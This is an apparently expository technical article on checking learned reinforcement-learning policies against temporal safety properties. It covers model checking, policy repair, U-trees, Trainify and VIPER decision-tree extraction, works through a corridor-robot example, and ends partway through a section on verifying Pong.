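# Compact Representations of Learned Policies for Checking Temporal Safety Properties

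## Policies, temporal properties and how they are checked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on its current state or its history of observations. Most policies today are neural networks. They often perform very well, but an engineer who wants to know whether the robot will ever drive into a wall has only a long list of numerical weights to examine.

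One line of research represents the learned policy compactly and then applies formal verification, a set of techniques for proving that hardware and software behave as intended. The compact form, called a succinct representation, is a description of the policy much shorter than a table listing an action for every state. In *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning* (2013), Pathak, Pulina and colleagues argued that abstraction in learning is useful for obtaining succinct policies as well as for scale. Besides the policy, a proof requires a model of the environment and an exact statement of what must hold.

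### The environment, the policy and the induced chain

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification tool Storm, defines it, in slightly simplified notation, as $M = (S, s_0, A, P, L)$. Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $s_0$ is the initial state and $A$ is a finite set of actions. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The labelling $L$ attaches to each state the simple facts that hold there, such as "goal" or "collision", and properties refer to these labels. Most safety checks don't use the reward that drives learning, but they do require the transition probabilities, which many learning algorithms never need to know.

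An MDP leaves the choice of action open, and a policy settles it. In the simplest case the policy is a function $\pi$ from states to actions. Once $\pi$ makes every choice, only chance remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain $M_\pi$, with transition probabilities

$$P_\pi(s,s') = P(s,\pi(s),s').$$

Some learned policies are random, choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The chain's transition probabilities then average over the actions: $P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s')$. A policy with memory also induces a chain. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) gives the general construction, in which each state of the chain is an entire history, so the chain can have infinitely many states. If the memory has only finitely many settings, each state of the chain can instead be a pair of environment state and memory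 setting.

As a small example, suppose a robot drives down a corridor and has four states: start, near obstacle, goal and collision. From start, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and ends up near the obstacle with probability 0.1. Near the obstacle, it has two actions, backing off slowly or backing off fast. The slow action returns it to start with probability 0.7 and leads to a collision with probability 0.3. For the fast action, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The run ends at the goal or in a collision. The MDP contains both actions, and a policy picks one of them, which leaves a Markov chain with four states.

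### Safety, reachability and reach-avoid

A temporal property is a statement about whole runs of a system. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, which lets them say exactly what a safety property is. Informally, it says that something bad never happens. Formally, $\Phi$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

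$$\sigma \notin \Phi \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin \Phi,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. "The robot never collides" qualifies, because a collision happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards undoes it. A liveness property is the opposite case, in which every finite beginning still has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is one: after ten thousand fruitless steps it might still arrive.

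"The robot reaches the goal within 200 steps" is a safety property under this definition, because if the robot hasn't reached the goal after 200 steps, nothing it does later can satisfy the property. The deadline matters in practice because it makes the property possible to refute with a finite run, which can't be done for "the robot eventually reaches the goal".

Engineers write such statements in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" it adds four operators, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain in words: X (at the next step), F (now or at some later step), G (now and at every later step) and U (the first statement holds until the second becomes true, which must happen). Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts bounds on the probability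 of runs. Its grammar, as it appears in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), has two layers:

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \neg\varphi \mid \mathrm{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi] \qquad \psi ::= \mathrm{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathrm{U}^{\le k}\,\varphi$$

The formulas $\varphi$ are true or false in a state, and the formulas $\psi$ are true or false of a run. $\bowtie$ stands for a comparison such as $\le$ or $\ge$, and $k$ is a limit on the number of steps, which is optional in the full logic. $\mathrm{F}\,\varphi$ abbreviates "true U $\varphi$".

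| Property | In words | LTL | PCTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robot never collides | G ¬collision | P≤0.05 [F collision] |
| Reachability | The robot eventually reaches the goal | F goal | P≥0.95 [F goal] |
| Reach-avoid | The robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way | ¬collision U goal | P≥0.95 [¬collision U goal] |

Reach-avoid combines a safety part (no collision before the goal) with a liveness part (the robot eventually reaches the goal). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. The until formula allows collisions after the robot reaches the goal, and ruling those out as well requires G ¬collision ∧ F goal.

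The two PCTL entries for safety and reachability are weaker than the corresponding LTL entries. The corridor example shows the difference for reachability. The robot could shuttle between start and the obstacle for ever, so F goal does not hold of every run. But each round trip has probability 0.07, so the probability of shuttling for ever is zero, and this possibility does not affect the result of a probabilistic check.

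### Model checking the corridor

Model checking means automatically deciding whether a model of a system satisfies a temporal property. For a system without probabilities, the checker explores every possible run. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. For a Markov chain, the checker mainly solves equations.

Take the slow policy and the bound P≤0.05 [F collision]. Write $x_s$ for the probability of eventually colliding from start and $x_n$ for the same probability from near the obstacle. At the goal it is 0 and at a collision it is 1. Each remaining state takes the average of its successors:

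$$x_s = 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.1\,x_n, \qquad x_n = 0.7\,x_s + 0.3 \cdot 1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_s = 0.07\,x_s + 0.03$, so $x_s = 0.03/0.93$, about 3.2%. The policy meets the 5% bound. Adding up the probabilities of the runs that end in a collision gives the same figure, as a geometric series whose first term is 0.03 for colliding on the first approach to the obstacle and whose second is 0.07 × 0.03 for colliding on the second approach.

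With the fast policy, the second equation becomes $x_n = 0.4\,x_s + 0.6$. Then $x_s = 0.06/0.96$, or 6.25%, which exceeds the 5% bound. The run from start to near obstacle to collision is a counterexample by itself, because its probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. In larger chains, no single run is likely enough, so a counterexample is a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound.

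A policy can satisfy the 5% bound even if the robot crashes on nearly half its visits to a state, provided those visits are rare. For example, if the robot near the obstacle either collides or returns to start, the bound holds for any collision probability there up to about 0.47.

Tools such as Storm do the same thing at a larger scale. Storm builds the model from a high-level description, simplifies it, and solves the equations numerically. Volk and colleagues use the running example of First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Their model has 22,469 states. It leaves the choice of fruit open, so Storm computes the highest probability of winning over all policies, which is 0.6314. In the corridor, the same kind of query would return 3.2% as the lowest achievable collision probability and 6.25% as the highest.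 One can then fix the policy that is best for winning, form its induced chain, and check other properties of it. For example, this policy gathers all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy aimed at cherries.

Two further results from the tutorial show how much such numbers depend on the solver's precision and the probabilities in the model. When Volk and colleagues loosened the solver's precision from one in a million to 0.1, the computed winning probability fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When they let each probability of the die vary by up to 1/36 around 1/6, the best achievable winning probability ranged from 0.43, with the die probabilities least favourable to the players, to 0.80, with the most favourable. A model checker's result is about the model, so if the real corridor robot drifts towards the obstacle one time in five, the 3.2% figure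 does not apply to it.

### Properties that need memory

The equations above work because "has collided" is a fact about the current state, but many LTL properties depend on earlier states. Suppose the robot is allowed near the obstacle at most once, which in LTL is G (near → X G ¬near). When the robot is at start, we cannot tell from that state alone whether it has already been near the obstacle.

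To track past visits, the checker converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one by one and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. This formula needs only three states: $q_0$ (no visit yet), $q_1$ (one visit) and $q_2$ (two or more visits, so the property has failed). The checker then forms the product of the chain and the automaton. A product state is a pair, such as (start, $q_0$), and it changes as the robot moves and the automaton reads the new label. The corridor's start state now appears in separate copies, one for each automaton state that can occur there.

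From (start, $q_0$) the slow policy reaches (near, $q_1$) with probability 0.1, returns to (start, $q_1$) with probability 0.7, and from there reaches (near, $q_2$) with probability 0.1. It therefore violates the property with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.7%. The fast policy violates it with probability only 0.4%, because it crashes more often before it can return for a second visit. The specification leaves out collisions, so an undesirable policy does better on it.

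General LTL formulas can express properties such as "visit both offices infinitely often", which no finite run can establish or refute. These formulas are usually translated into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has pairs of sets of internal states. It accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. In a finite Markov chain, a run eventually enters, with probability one, a group of states that it can never leave, and then visits every state in the group infinitely often, so the group determines whether the run is accepted. The probability that the chain satisfies the formula therefore equals the probability of reaching an accepting group in the product of the chain and the automaton, a result that *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) calls the crux of the method. This reachability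 probability can be computed with linear equations as before, but the system is larger because the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes.

### One decision or many steps

All of this concerns the policy and the environment running together, but much of the work on neural policies checks something narrower. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by paradigm (formal or probabilistic), temporal scope (step-wise, covering a single decision, or multi-step, covering a trajectory) and strength of guarantee. A sound method never labels an unsafe policy safe, a complete one always reaches a verdict, and a probabilistic one gives a result that holds with a stated confidence.

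Their example of a step-wise check involves a robot that reads distance sensors and scores three actions, forward ($y_0$), left ($y_1$) and right ($y_2$). When an obstacle is directly ahead, the check requires $\max(y_1,y_2) > y_0$ for every sensor reading within a small margin of the expected one, so forward never gets the highest score. A solver can search for a reading that violates this condition, or it can compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole range of readings. This kind of check is the more mature because neither method needs a model of the environment.

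The multi-step version of the same task requires the state $s_t$ to lie outside the set of collision states for every allowed starting state $s_0$ and every time $t \ge 0$. Other authors call the single-step version open-loop verification and the multi-step version closed-loop verification.

A policy can pass every single-decision test and still fail a temporal property. The simplest cause is that small risks add up. The slow corridor policy always takes the safer of its two actions near the obstacle, which is the most a single-decision test could require, yet a robot that makes 20 such trips has a 48% chance of at least one collision. A policy can also fail without any randomness. A robot that faces a wall and keeps alternating between left and right turns never selects "forward", so it passes the sensor test but fails reachability. A correct decision can also come too late, when it is no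 longer physically possible to avoid a violation.

The last of these has happened in ACAS Xu, a well-known benchmark. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, and researchers have spent years verifying an early neural-network version of it. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most of this work checks rules about a single decision, for example that the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They instead put the networks in a loop with a model of the two aircraft and worked backwards from collision states. Their assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight, yet the method usually found a collision in under a minute. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon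 as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system steers it back in.

Random testing would have had trouble finding some of these. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 0.07 collisions each. Bak and Tran did prove safety for part of the range. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the system modified to round the state it receives to a grid, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision.

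A policy can also fail the step-wise test and still be safe over time. For example, a policy that would drive forward into an obstacle in some state fails the test for that state, even if it never gets there. A step-wise result is therefore useful evidence about one decision, but it doesn't establish whether the policy is safe in the long run. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, states that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the controlled system stays safe over time.

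Multi-step checks take more computation, and continuous states make them harder still, because a checker cannot list every possible position and speed. Verifiers instead compute reachable sets, which contain all the states the agent can be in after a given number of steps from any allowed start. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses these sets to define reach-avoid for a system that runs for $T$ steps. Every starting state must lead into the goal set at some step up to $T$, and the reachable set must not touch the unsafe set at any step. Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed for a neural policy, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this larger set does not touch the unsafe set, the system is safe. If the two overlap, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states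 the agent cannot reach. The over-approximation tends to become looser as the number of steps grows. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle. Marzari and colleagues include only three multi-step methods in their table and report that the area has no standard benchmarks.

### Four forms of a policy

The difficulty of the multi-step question depends partly on how the policy is written down. A table lists an action for every state, so a model checker can use it directly, but the table grows with the state space. A neural network computes an action by passing the state through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. A decision tree selects an action by applying a sequence of tests to the state, usually comparing one variable with a threshold. An automaton, or finite-state controller, stores one of finitely many internal states as memory, updates it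 after each observation, and uses it to choose an action.

A compact policy is not necessarily easy to check. The ACAS Xu networks began as an enormous table, which engineers replaced with 45 neural networks that took up a thousandth of the space. The networks fit on an aircraft, but nobody knew how to verify them. Decision trees can also be larger than necessary. When Volk and colleagues converted Storm's winning policy for the orchard game into a decision tree by the default method, the tree was 15 layers deep, partly because Storm had broken ties between equally good actions arbitrarily. They got a small tree only after supplying better tests by hand and searching for a policy that was both good and easy to express. The resulting policy amounts to picking whichever fruit has the most left on its tree.

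## The iCub robot's reaching policy as a small Markov chain

Engineers usually split a learning problem into levels to make it easier to learn. An upper level chooses among a few large moves and a lower level carries them out, so the agent has far fewer combinations to try. In 2013 Pathak and colleagues argued that such a hierarchy can also make the upper level's policy small enough for a model checker to examine what the agent will do over time.

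They reach this conclusion by considering two alternatives for a robot whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The first is to cut every variable into small intervals and treat each combination as a state. With $k$ intervals for each of $d$ variables there are $k^d$ states, so an arm with seven joints and ten intervals per joint has ten million, and adding the speed of each joint raises this to $10^{14}$. The second is to fit a function that generalises from the states the agent has visited to those nearby, without listing states. Their example is radial basis functions, which add up bell-shaped curves centred on different points. Such functions learn from few observations, but in their view one can then no longer reason about temporal properties. That is too strong today, since verifiers can follow some neural policies through many steps, as Bak and Tran did with ACAS Xu, although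 this remains much harder than checking a small finite chain.

### From arm movements to a chain

*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) uses the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, as its example. The robot must reach for objects close to obstacles while keeping the probability of a collision low.

The low-level motion control is hand-written and modelled on human arm movements, so the learner never controls the joints directly. It chooses from a finite set of actions in a finite set of states, which makes the rest of the method possible. It learned in a simulator because trial and error near real obstacles could damage the robot.

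Learning produced a stochastic, or random, policy that favours the better actions. The formula appears in a sister project on air hockey, in which a simulated robot arm learns to defend its goal. There Pathak, Metta and colleagues, in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, use

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\kappa Q(s,b)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the learned estimate of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the policy favours high estimates. An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability, including the dangerous ones. Penalising collisions during learning lowers their $Q$-values, but the 2013 argument is that this can't push the overall risk arbitrarily low. Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots*, make a related point about multi-objective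 learning, which treats safety as a separate goal alongside the task. They argue that it does not by itself ensure safe behaviour overall, and that the learning methods designed for safety yield deterministic policies, which are less flexible or effective in practice.

In the air hockey project, the researchers estimated the transition probabilities by running the simulator and recording which state followed which. This method needs no equations for the arm, but it gives only estimates, which the model checker treats as exact. A transition that has occurred 100 times without a collision could still have a 3% collision probability, because at that probability, 100 occurrences would include no collisions about 5% of the time.

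The chain also describes only the upper level. It records the state before and after each motion, so if the arm touches an obstacle partway through, the contact appears in the chain only if the simulator flags it. The hand-written motions keep the policy small, but the proof assumes their behaviour without verifying it.

### Finding the risky paths and repairing them

The safety requirement on the chain is a PCTL bound like P≤0.05 [F collision] in the corridor example. Suppose the corridor robot has learned a stochastic policy that, near the obstacle, backs off fast 80% of the time and slowly 20% of the time. The collision probability there is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the probability of eventually colliding from start is 0.054/0.954, or about 5.7%, so the policy violates the 5% bound.

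A model checker such as PRISM or MRMC computes that number, and COMICS finds the counterexample. In the corridor, the counterexample is again the direct path to a collision, now with probability 0.054, and it shows where to intervene. If the robot backs off fast only 57% of the time, the risk falls just below 5%. In the formula above, this means reducing $\kappa(Q_{\text{fast}} - Q_{\text{slow}})$ from about 1.39 to 0.28, so the repair changes the same numbers that learning produced.

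The air hockey project automated this. The researchers reasoned that a state is worse the closer it is to an unsafe state later on the path, so they adjusted the $Q$-values along the paths much as is done with eligibility traces, a learning technique that spreads credit or blame backwards over recent steps. Their algorithm takes the policy's current risk as its first target and repairs the policy until COMICS finds no counterexample at that level. It then lowers the target slightly and repeats until the risk is below the required bound.

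In the 2013 argument, repair depends on "mild assumptions" such as a chain without loops. Whether that assumption is mild depends on the task. A reach that always brings the hand closer to the object has no loops, but the corridor robot creates one every time it backs up to the start. Loops complicate repair because changing one state alters the risk of every state that leads to it, which may include the changed state itself.

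Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, published a method in 2015 whose proof does not need that assumption. Let $p_s$ be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s$, which the model checker has already computed. A local repair changes the transition probabilities out of $s$ from $P$ to $P'$ so that

$$\sum_{s'} P'(s,s')\,p_{s'} < \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{s'}.$$

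The repair makes the robot more likely to move to neighbouring states with lower old risks, but it may not add a transition or remove one entirely. The paper proves that each such step lowers the risk from at least one state and raises it from none. This is because applying the new probabilities once to the old risks can only lower them, and repeating this can only lower them further as they converge to the new risks. The paper also proves that when no local repair is left, the risk from the initial state is as low as the allowed changes can make it.

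The algorithm chooses where to repair by finding the most probable path to an unsafe state, and it prefers states near the end of that path. If it repaired an early state first, repairing a state further along the path could change the risks and partly undo the earlier repair.

### What repair achieved

The abstract of the iCub study calls automated repair "feasible and highly effective" but doesn't give the number of states or the collision probability before or after repair. The 2015 paper gives full figures for a different controller, also obtained by reinforcement learning. This controller steers a robot across a square grid to a goal without entering "fatal" squares. The aim was to reduce the probability of ending in a fatal square to 0.1%.

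| Grid | States | Risk before | Risk after | Transitions changed | Model-checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 2,305 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 621 of 17,859 | 0.8 s |
| 128 × 128 | 16,385 | 15.0% | 0.1% | 640 of 129,539 | 15 s |
| 256 × 256 | 65,537 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 888 of 521,219 | 129 s |
| 512 × 512, checking after every 20 repairs | 262,145 | 16.8% | 0% | 1,760 of 2,091,011 | 145 s |
| 1024 × 1024, checking after every 100 repairs | 1,048,577 | 10.5% | 3.6% | 2,400 of 8,376,323 | 378 s |

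The repairs are small relative to the chain. On the 256 × 256 grid, changing fewer than 0.2% of the transitions removed nearly all the risk. On the largest grid, the repairs missed the target, leaving a risk of 3.6%, 36 times the target level. When the algorithm checked the chain after every repair, it reached the 45-minute limit on the two largest grids. The edits themselves took a few milliseconds.

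The table does not show how often the repaired robot still reaches its goal. The algorithm tries to keep the changes small, but a robot that avoided fatal squares by wandering around a safe corner would score just as well. In *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella concede that greedy repair can take rewards into account only heuristically and "in a quite restricted manner". The air hockey experiments are encouraging because they showed that repair need not make the policy worse at its task, but they do not guarantee that it won't. The specification could include a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, though the published greedy method handles a single upper bound on risk.

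The same three researchers propose checking the robot's policy twice, first in the factory and then in the user's home. In the factory, experts let the robot learn in simulation from observations of a trainer, and they reshape the reward if the check fails. At home, the robot gathers observations of its user and learns again. The new policy has to be checked because the new observations define a new model. If it fails, it can be repaired, and if the repaired policy also fails, the robot is reset. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2015) tests this scenario and describes the researchers' own earlier test cases as "relatively simple and confined". For the harder problem of getting a humanoid to stand up, *Combining static and runtime methods to achieve safe standing-up for humanoid robots* adds monitoring while the robot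 runs, which can catch some errors in a model built beforehand.

The cycle of learning, checking and repairing predates the iCub work. In "Asimovian adaptive agents" (2000), Diana Gordon studied agents whose plans are finite-state automata. The agents change their plans by evolutionary learning while they operate, recheck them after each change, and repair them if a constraint fails. Gordon mainly wanted to reduce the time that rechecking takes, which also limits the grid robot. She did this partly by proving that certain kinds of change preserve certain kinds of property, so that no recheck is necessary. For example, deleting a possible move creates no new runs, so it cannot break a proof that something never happens. Most repairs to a probabilistic policy still need a recheck, because shifting probability away from one risk can shift it towards another.

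### U-trees and the choice of where to split

The iCub method depends on someone designing a good set of states by hand. The 2013 argument is for instead using the U-tree, which learns the states from experience. Andrew McCallum introduced the U-tree in 1996, and William Uther and Manuela Veloso extended it to continuous variables in 1998.

A U-tree is a decision tree whose leaves serve as the agent's states. It begins with a single leaf, so the agent treats every situation alike. As the agent acts, it stores each step: what it observed, what it did, what reward $r$ it received and what came next. For each stored step, the algorithm estimates the long-run value as

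$$q = r + \gamma\,V(\ell'),$$

where $\ell'$ is the leaf the agent reached next, $V(\ell')$ is the current estimate of that leaf's value, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The algorithm then tries out possible splits of a leaf, such as "is the obstacle closer than 10 cm?", and compares the $q$ values on the two sides for the same action. A statistical test, typically the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the leaf splits. The algorithm recalculates the values of all leaves, treating them as the states of a small MDP, and looks for further splits until none passes the test. McCallum's version can also split on earlier observations, which gives the policy a limited memory.

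The tree is attractive for verification because it stays coarse wherever detail makes no difference to reward. Pathak and colleagues say this kind of abstraction is known to preserve the good properties of discrete states, but they cite no result for this, and I think the claim is only partly right. There are finitely many leaves, so a model checker can list them. But a state in a Markov chain must contain everything that matters for predicting the next state, and a leaf may omit some of that information.

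In the corridor example, suppose one leaf covers two spots near the obstacle, and the slow action collides with probability 0.1 at the farther spot and 0.5 at the closer one. If the robot visits them equally often, the average is 0.3 and the chain over leaves correctly gives a collision risk of 3.2%. Now suppose a change to the policy at start sends every visit to the closer spot. The true risk rises to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which exceeds the 5% bound, but the chain still gives 3.2% until someone collects new data. Repair makes this kind of change, so a repaired U-tree policy needs new estimates before its safety check can be trusted.

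The splitting test also depends only on reward. If collisions are penalized, the two spots differ in value, and the leaf will split given enough data. But a good policy rarely collides, so there is least data in the cases where safety is hardest to check. A requirement that doesn't affect reward, such as visiting the obstacle at most once, never causes a split.

### Splitting where the proof fails

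*Trainify*, a 2022 tool by Jin, Tian and colleagues, splits states by a different criterion. It starts with a coarse division of the state space, trains a neural network on it, and refines the division wherever verification fails. This adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique in model checking.

Trainify's running example is the mountain car, a benchmark in which a car in a valley must reach the top of the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity. Trainify divides the state space into boxes, each covering an interval of positions and an interval of velocities, and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore has four inputs instead of two, and it must choose the same action everywhere in a box. The policy is equivalent to a finite table that assigns an action to each box, however large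 the network is.

Trainify computes which boxes the car can reach from each box in one step. For positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, the next position lies between 0 and 0.22, because each step adds the velocity to the position. A similar calculation bounds the next velocity. Every box that overlaps the resulting region counts as a possible successor, so the model over-approximates the car's behavior. The model checker then tests properties that must hold on every run, such as "the car eventually reaches the hilltop".

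When a property fails, the checker returns the boxes where it fails. Trainify halves these boxes along only the variables that appear in the property, then resumes training. For the hilltop property, the box above splits at position 0.1 and keeps its full range of velocities. This limits the number of boxes, but it can leave an important variable coarse, such as velocity for a car climbing a hill. Trainify doesn't test whether a counterexample is real, so a false alarm leads to another round of training and checking.

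Jin and colleagues compared Trainify with conventional training on six control tasks.

Jin and colleagues checked the conventionally trained networks with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes reachable sets. All 16 checks succeeded for the policies they trained with Trainify, against 8 of 16 for the conventional ones. The comparison somewhat overstates Trainify's advantage, because six of the eight missing results concern properties that Verisig does not support. In the other two cases, Verisig was inconclusive, and simulation showed that the conventional policies violated the property.

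Across ten pairs of networks, the Trainify version earned more reward in four, the same in four and slightly less in two. Training usually took longer. On the largest network for Tora, a task about stabilising a cart on a spring, it took 495 seconds per round against 239. Checking time hardly depends on the size of the network, because Trainify only needs the network's action for each box. When the mountain car's network grew from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, Trainify's time for the hilltop check rose from 27 seconds to 29, while Verisig's rose from 46 to 3,709. On a simpler task with a small network, Verisig took 5 seconds and Trainify took 89.

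Counterexamples can also correct the policy without changing the states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* feeds them back into training as examples of what to avoid and reports up to 70% fewer training episodes on puzzles such as Sokoban.

Trainify's proofs need the exact equations of motion and assume that each action has a single definite outcome. The iCub researchers needed neither, because they estimated a Markov chain from simulation. Trainify also bounds the successors of a box with a general-purpose numerical optimiser. If the optimiser stops short of the true maximum, the box it returns is too small and the proof may miss a reachable state. Trainify is also limited in scale. Its six tasks have at most four state variables each, and it describes simple boxes as suited to systems with few dimensions. A seven-jointed arm has fourteen variables, counting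 joint angles and speeds, and even splitting the range of each variable once produces 16,384 boxes.

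## Copying a Pong or cart-pole network into a decision tree

Trainify and the U-tree make the policy compact while the agent is still learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead let a neural network learn the task without restrictions and then trained a decision tree to imitate it. This is usually called distillation, and the imitated network is the oracle. Researchers still compare new tree policies with those from the paper's algorithm, VIPER.

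Training a network first and then copying it into a tree makes sense because trees are hard to train by trial and error. In cart-pole, a standard task, a moving cart must keep a hinged pole upright. A method that trained a tree directly on this task scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER's trees score the full 200. Bastani and colleagues build on earlier work suggesting that networks beat simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a small tree may play as well as the network, and the network can help to find it.

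### The loop and its weights

The simplest way to copy a policy is to record the oracle playing and fit a tree to its choices. This tends to fail because the tree makes a small mistake, ends up in a state the oracle never visits, and has no data on what to do there. An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the copy play and asking the oracle what it would have done. VIPER adds weights to that scheme. Each round has four steps:

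1. Play a batch of games with the current tree (in the first round, with the oracle) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the oracle's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, favouring states where a wrong action would be expensive.
4. Fit a new tree to that set with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time.

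After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation. For the Atari game Pong, it ran 80 rounds of 10 games.

To define "expensive", let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the oracle can expect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total if the agent takes action $a$ now and the oracle makes every later choice. The loss of a tree $\pi$ in state $s$ is

$$\ell(s,\pi) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s)),$$

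which is zero when the tree agrees with the oracle. The weight of a state is the loss from the worst possible action there:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Suppose the worst action in one state lowers the expected reward from 100 to 99, and the worst action in another lowers it from 100 to 20. The weights are these drops, 1 and 80, so a recorded visit to the second state is 80 times as likely to enter the training set.

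Some training methods produce a network that gives only a probability for each action, with no estimate of future reward. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q^*$. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one, which is only an indirect guide to how much reward a mistake would lose. The trees in the two safety proofs below were copied from oracles of this type.

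### Why the weights give smaller trees

If we average the loss over the states that the tree itself visits in a game of $T$ steps and multiply by $T$, we get exactly the reward that the tree gives up compared with the oracle. Counting disagreements with the oracle does not measure this lost reward and can rank a worse policy above a better one. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a row of states that has a large prize just off the row near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The oracle walks left and steps off the row to collect the large prize. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the oracle in only one state but earns nothing because it never steps off, while a policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the oracle.

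They also prove a performance bound. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the policies $\hat\pi$ from $N$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the oracle, $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any policy of the chosen kind achieves on the states visited during training, and the last term stays roughly constant as games get longer. The number of rounds has to grow roughly with $\ell_{\max}^2 T^2 \log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted loss.

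The middle term of the corresponding bound for DAGGER is $uT\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ measures disagreements without weighting them and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, one mistake can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$. VIPER's bound has no factor $u$ because its weighted loss already includes the reward lost through mistakes. This makes the bound tighter when the tree is accurate in the few states where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

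The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one whose only low point is the global minimum, and fitting a decision tree does not satisfy this. The bound therefore holds for a more general algorithm, Q-DAGGER, and VIPER adapts it to trees as a heuristic. The evidence that weighting helps trees is experimental. The table shows the smallest tree that reached a given score in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21:

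| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

This is probably because every test adds nodes to the tree, and CART puts its tests where they remove the most error. The weights place most of the error in the moments that decide a point. Without them, CART uses many tests to reproduce what the oracle does when the ball is far away and almost any move will do.

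### Turning Pong into a formula

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version for a temporal proof, with a wall in place of the opponent. The ball bounces without friction, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. The state is the ball's position $(x,y)$, its velocity $(v_x,v_y)$ and the paddle's position $x_p$. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and the paddle isn't there.

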